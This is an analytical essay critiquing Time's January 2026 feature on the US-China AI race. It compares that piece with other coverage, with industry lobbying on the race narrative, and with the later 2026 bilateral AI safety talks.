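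More was happening on the Chinese side. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* describes the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that serves as China's counterpart to other countries' safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) called its creation "a pivotal moment" for how China governs its most advanced AI. They published the paper in June, five months before Campbell's reporting in Beijing.

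Chinese leaders were also talking about the danger of racing. At the 2025 World Economic Forum, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned against "reckless competition among countries", using the same word that Campbell later put to Li. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects this and similar statements. The institute campaigns for an international halt to the most advanced AI, so it has a reason to look for hopeful signs. Ding's speech was also good publicity for a country that was behind and would benefit if the United States slowed down. But Campbell quotes Xi on Taiwan and describes Beijing's industrial plans in detail, so he could have reported what Chinese leaders said about risk and asked Zhu or Li whether they meant it.

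Campbell could have told readers in one paragraph that the two countries had agreed on nuclear weapons, that official talks had since failed and that China now had its own safety network. The failure was worth reporting too, because a race is more dangerous when the competitors aren't talking.

Campbell can't be blamed for missing the later change in Washington, which ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* traces to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered dangerous enough to be destabilising. During the Trump-Xi summit in May, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in an interview that the "two AI superpowers are going to start talking", and more talks followed in the autumn.

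### Should a business feature cover safety?

*Time* filed the January feature under Business, and a reporter writing about companies and markets can't cover everything. The magazine also covered the missing subjects elsewhere. The Person of the Year story links to an article, *We're Not Ready for AI's Risks*, whose web address names Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists behind modern AI. According to the Maxwell School's *Yingyi Ma Cited in TIME Article on the Trump-Xi Summit and AI* (2026), *Time* reported in May 2026 that the Beijing summit had been mainly about trade, not AI governance. In September it published Gewirtz and Sheehan's opinion piece in favour of talks.

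This defence holds for much of the feature. Readers can understand why MiniMax charges less than OpenAI, or why Shanghai gives AgiBot free premises, without a paragraph on extinction. It also matters that Campbell's own published interview includes the guardrails question.

The argument fails where Campbell writes about more than business. He chose to cover AGI, military AI, a possible invasion of Taiwan and the quality of Chinese regulation, and safety is part of each of these. Most readers of a magazine article don't go on to read its companions, and the May and September pieces came months too late to help anyone who read the feature in January.

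### Had the warnings quieted?

The Person of the Year story spends little space on the gravest danger, human extinction, and says this is because warnings about it have "mostly quieted". According to the story, people who expect AI to cause catastrophe, whom it calls "doomers", had been "marginalized" and were now a punch line for the people who run AI.

That was a reasonable description of public attention in December 2025. Fortune (2026) compared three people who left AI companies and posted warnings on their way out:

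| Person | Date | Company | Views of the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | May 2024 | OpenAI | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma | February 2026 | Anthropic | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon | September 2026 | Anthropic | More than 100 million within days |

Sharma wrote that "the world is in peril" two months after the *Time* story, and drew far less attention than Leike had. The view counts fit the claim that few people were listening that winter, but three posts are too few to prove a trend, and views don't show how many people read a post.

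Events stopped fitting *Time*'s account in September, after Coxon resigned over the possibility that AI could cause human extinction. His post drew at least 100 times as many views as Sharma's had at an early count. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that lawmakers, investors and millions of ordinary people had discovered a debate that AI researchers were already having routinely, with some putting the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or much higher. The experts had been discussing the risk without the public hearing them, and the *Time* articles did not distinguish this from the experts going quiet.

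Campbell told Li that the American push for safeguards had "disappeared." That was a fair description of the White House, but not of the country as a whole. The Person of the Year story itself reports that Trump was trying to stop states from passing their own AI laws, and that some Republican leaders were fighting him over it.

The claim about the punch line has held up worst. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), published in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, reported that the heads of leading AI companies were themselves calling for a slowdown. The centre works to reduce AI risks and welcomed the attention, but the calls came from the same group that had supposedly been laughing nine months earlier.

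## How other coverage framed the same rivalry

The race story was common in the press long before Campbell's January 2026 feature. *Contending Frames*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), searched more than seven million articles from 2012 to 2020 and compared four ways of writing about AI: as a competition, as killer robots, as an economic gold rush and as the end of work. Competition was the most common of the four, but many of the articles were plain financial reporting, and the paper suggests that most AI coverage might avoid politics altogether.

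CSET's earlier study *Mainframes* looked for the competition frame in more than 4,000 articles from three news outlets. Internationally, the French and Russian governments were the institutions it most often linked to using the frame to motivate people. Campbell's quotation from Putin in *‘AI Farms’* fits that finding.

Both counts end before ChatGPT's release. A newer one, *The Many Morals of AI* (2026), covers 12,924 news stories since 2022 from North America, the Middle East, China and India, and finds that North American news leans towards cautionary lessons. The January feature contains little caution, so by that standard it is unusual for an American magazine. The comparison is loose because the study measured the moral of each story, not whether it described a race, and a warning about China is also a cautionary lesson.

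Articles that match Campbell's in date or subject can show how else a writer could frame the same facts. They are selected examples, so they can't show how the rivalry was typically covered.

### Two sceptics, in 2019 and 2026

In July 2019, five months after *'AI Farms'*, Fortune published *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2019), an interview with Jeffrey Ding, an academic whom Campbell would quote in 2026. Ding's view was that people exaggerate China's strength in AI. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, rejected the idea of a single race in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), which Foreign Affairs published on 12 January 2026, fifteen days before Campbell's feature.

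| Piece | The contest | Who speaks | Safety and cooperation | What a reader would probably conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *‘AI Farms’*, February 2019, report | China's push to lead the world in AI | Workers, managers, one think-tank expert | Censorship and propaganda | China's rise depends partly on dull human work |
| Vanian, July 2019, interview | A race that people overstate | Ding | Privacy and face recognition | Fear of China could produce bad American policy |
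| Foreign Affairs, 12 January 2026, essay | Several contests at once | Kahl | The US should engage China on shared risks | Each country may lead in different fields |
| Campbell, 27 January 2026, feature | A race that adoption may decide | Mostly company heads | Very little | China may win |

Ding complained that people wrote about Chinese AI in a "vacuum", without comparing it with other countries' AI. Reports that China led in AI patents and papers left out that researchers outside China cited American work more often, which may mean the Chinese work was worse. China had a database of more than a billion facial images, but the FBI had over 640 million.

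Campbell mostly avoided that mistake in *‘AI Farms’*, where he set China's data against Silicon Valley's better algorithms. He did less well in 2026, when he cited China's sixfold lead in generative AI patents as a sign of its strength. Ding appears in the same feature, but he discusses diffusion. Vanian's interview is weak in a different way, because Ding is the only person in it and nobody tests his view. DeepSeek would have surprised anyone who took that view as a forecast.

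Kahl starts from nearly the same contrast as Campbell. He puts the US ahead in the most advanced models and far ahead in computing power, with American companies controlling roughly 70% of the world's total for AI and Chinese companies around 10%. He expects China to gain ground by selling cheaper models abroad and putting AI into machines and factories. Kahl and Mitre had earlier counted at least five races in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, including races to innovate, to bring AI into the economy and to shape the technology that other countries use.

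Campbell and Kahl draw different conclusions. Campbell separates inventing AI from spreading it, then suggests that spreading it may decide the whole race. Kahl says that a lead in one field doesn't automatically bring a lead in another, so he predicts "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity" with no outright winner. Kahl's conclusion is more convincing, because it's hard to see why success with robotaxis would cancel out a sevenfold advantage in computing power. But he still thinks in terms of competition. He wants the US to prepare for a longer contest and sees a danger in selling high-end American chips to China.

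News reports could also avoid fully accepting the race premise, though reporters have less freedom than essayists to argue with it. DW's *Where is the US-China AI 'race' heading in 2026?* (2026) came out three days before Campbell's feature and covered much the same ground, with American companies ahead at the frontier and China "holding its own" with cheap, popular models and plans for an AI-powered economy. The headline puts "race" in quotation marks, though an editor may have added them. The summary under it ranks the two countries without predicting that either will win.

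### Who gains from the race story

A few months after the feature, Transformer, an online publication about AI, published *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which explains how technology companies promoted the idea of a race. The article dates American fears to China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI. It cites a New Yorker report that Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials that year about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of public dollars so that his company could compete. One official later concluded that Altman was making a sales pitch.

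Since then, companies have used the race to ask for very different things:

- **Less regulation.** In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting innovation in areas such as face recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a Californian bill to require safety tests of powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI".
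- **Military contracts.** Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale won one worth $249 million.
- **Tighter chip limits.** Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that China could surpass the US economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first.
- **Looser chip limits.** Nvidia argued that America "wins" by sharing its technology with the world.
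- **A long list of favours.** OpenAI's proposals for Trump's AI Action Plan mention China more than 30 times, in support of faster data-centre construction, more government use of AI and weaker copyright limits on training data.

Anthropic and Nvidia used the US-China AI race to argue for opposite policies. The race alone therefore doesn't determine what a government should do, which makes it useful to lobbyists.

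Transformer discloses ties of its own. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has close links with Anthropic and has funded CSET and RAND, two research groups that appear to have shaped Biden's chip policy. Transformer also acknowledges in the article that some people who talk about the race sincerely believe in it. A company can profit from a true argument, and the evidence about lobbying doesn't prove that journalists got the story from lobbyists.

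R. David Edelman, who worked on technology policy in the Obama White House, made a related point in Brookings' June podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026). He called the race mostly "a rationalization of policy" in the US, but thought it was more deeply rooted in Chinese politics. His fellow guest Kyle Chan said the idea "flattens everything". When the host later asked which country was better placed to lead, Edelman picked the US, while Chan picked the US for software and China for robots and other machines. A journalist writing for a general magazine will find it hard to avoid naming winners when two specialists did so just after rejecting the idea of a race.

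Campbell's articles examine these interests only in part. The Person of the Year story, by three writers, comes closest, presenting Krishnan's case for speed and then describing what technology companies gained from Trump's policies. Campbell questioned the race framing when he interviewed Li, but he repeats it in the feature. The feature also quotes Jensen Huang, whose company was among those telling Washington how to win the race.

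Chinese companies, by contrast, often want to stay out of the story. In March 2025, the Columbia Journalism Review interviewed Viola Zhou, who covers Chinese technology for the news site Rest of World. Zhou said entrepreneurs in China avoid English-language reporters because "whatever they say becomes part of a US-China story". Many of them want to do business in America. After DeepSeek's breakthrough, Zhou read its researchers' online posts and found them discussing technical problems with researchers at American companies. She thought they saw the breakthrough more as a scientific achievement than as a victory over anyone.

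What Zhou's contacts feared is roughly what happened to He Xiaopeng, whose flying vehicle became an example in Campbell's passage about Taiwan.

### Other writers in Time

The best comparison in *Time* for Campbell's feature is *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall and Gordon, 2023), a news report on the first such summit, held in November 2023. Henshall and Gordon took the rivalry as seriously as Campbell does, calling the countries "the two AI superpowers" and explaining the latest American limits on chips. But they focused on whether the two could cooperate anyway, after both signed a declaration on the risks of AI at the summit.

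They put the question to four researchers, none of whom ran an AI company. Robert Trager of Oxford thought countries could cooperate without being friends, as the US and the Soviet Union did in 1968 when they agreed to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a military affairs think tank, was doubtful. He said American diplomats complained that China uses shared problems such as climate change in its wider contest with the US, and he suggested that Beijing might join safety discussions partly to buy time. Ding said it was important that China had come. Sihao Huang, also at Oxford, pointed out that China's use of AI for surveillance at home was hard to reconcile with the international agreements it signs.

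*Time* filed that report under Business, the same section as Campbell's feature. A reporter has more reason to write about safety at a safety summit than on a factory visit. But if Campbell had included even one exchange like the one between Trager and Drexel, readers would have learned that people disagreed about whether the race had to go on as it was.

Opinion writers in *Time* went further. Tse (2025), in *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S*, attacked the argument that Americans needn't care about AI safety because the Chinese don't. Brian Tse runs Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, so he has a professional interest in the subject, but he offered facts that anyone could check:

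- China's national emergency plan lists AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks.
- Its regulators require safety assessments before companies release generative AI.
- They had recently removed more than 3,500 AI products from the market for breaking the rules.
- China issued more national AI standards in the first half of 2025 than in the previous three years together.

These facts concern more than one kind of safety. Chinese regulators also police political content and data security, and we learn little about whether anyone is guarding against loss of control when they remove a product for either reason. Even so, Tse published this three months before Campbell interviewed Li, who could have explained how the assessments worked in practice.

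In the other opinion piece, from September 2026, Gewirtz and Sheehan call for talks, but the headline still refers to the race. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, had already proposed "AI safety in parallel" that July in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026), which presented it as a modest, pragmatic idea. Campbell could have used this approach and still kept the competition that makes his feature interesting.

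### After Washington and Beijing agreed to talk

By September 2026, the subject Campbell had left out was the main news. The US and China said they would resume official talks on AI safety after a two-year halt, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was to lead the American side. Before Trump and Xi met, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) put AI at the top of their agenda because of worries about catastrophic risks. After the meeting, Axios ran the headline "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions".

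Commentators were now debating what US-China talks should achieve rather than whether to hold them. In her Bloomberg column *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) proposed the modest goal of each side learning what the other fears and how it is responding. She also wanted the talks kept apart from the trade dispute. She reported that a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster had warned that safety talks could become another way to contain the country's technological rise, a worry that rarely appears in American coverage.

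The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, went further, urging the two governments to discuss loss of control directly and begin talks on how to moderate the speed of AI development. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, published in Fortune, Wagman (2026) proposed a pact with agreed warning signs and enforceable brakes, designed to work without trust. Seven years earlier, Fortune had reported that Americans overestimated China. In November, Lonergan (2026) addressed the question for national-security readers in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*

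The race still featured in all of this coverage, and safety came up mostly as a complication of it. In June, Brookings had asked whether there really was a race. Three months later it published a discussion called *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026), a title that presupposes there is something to lose.

In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) examined an argument he often heard: America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't unless China does, and China won't. He noticed that many people who made this argument began by admitting they weren't experts on China, so he spent two weeks questioning a dozen people who were.

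Sheehan told him that the two countries really are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side has reason to press on even though both would be better off holding back. But Sheehan doubted that the first country to reach superintelligence would gain a permanent, decisive advantage over the other. If he is right, slowing down would be much less risky, because coming second would be much less disastrous.

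Some of the answers also cast doubt on the central contrast in Campbell's feature, between an America pursuing AGI and a China spreading AI through its factories. Sheehan still broadly supported it, but Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, who called himself an outlier, thought Chinese companies were more serious about AGI than most people believed. Thompson added that leaked remarks from a closed investor meeting in May 2026 showed that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was devoted to building AGI. Campbell couldn't have known about that meeting in January. Several AI experts would have endorsed his contrast then, but they were less certain by September.
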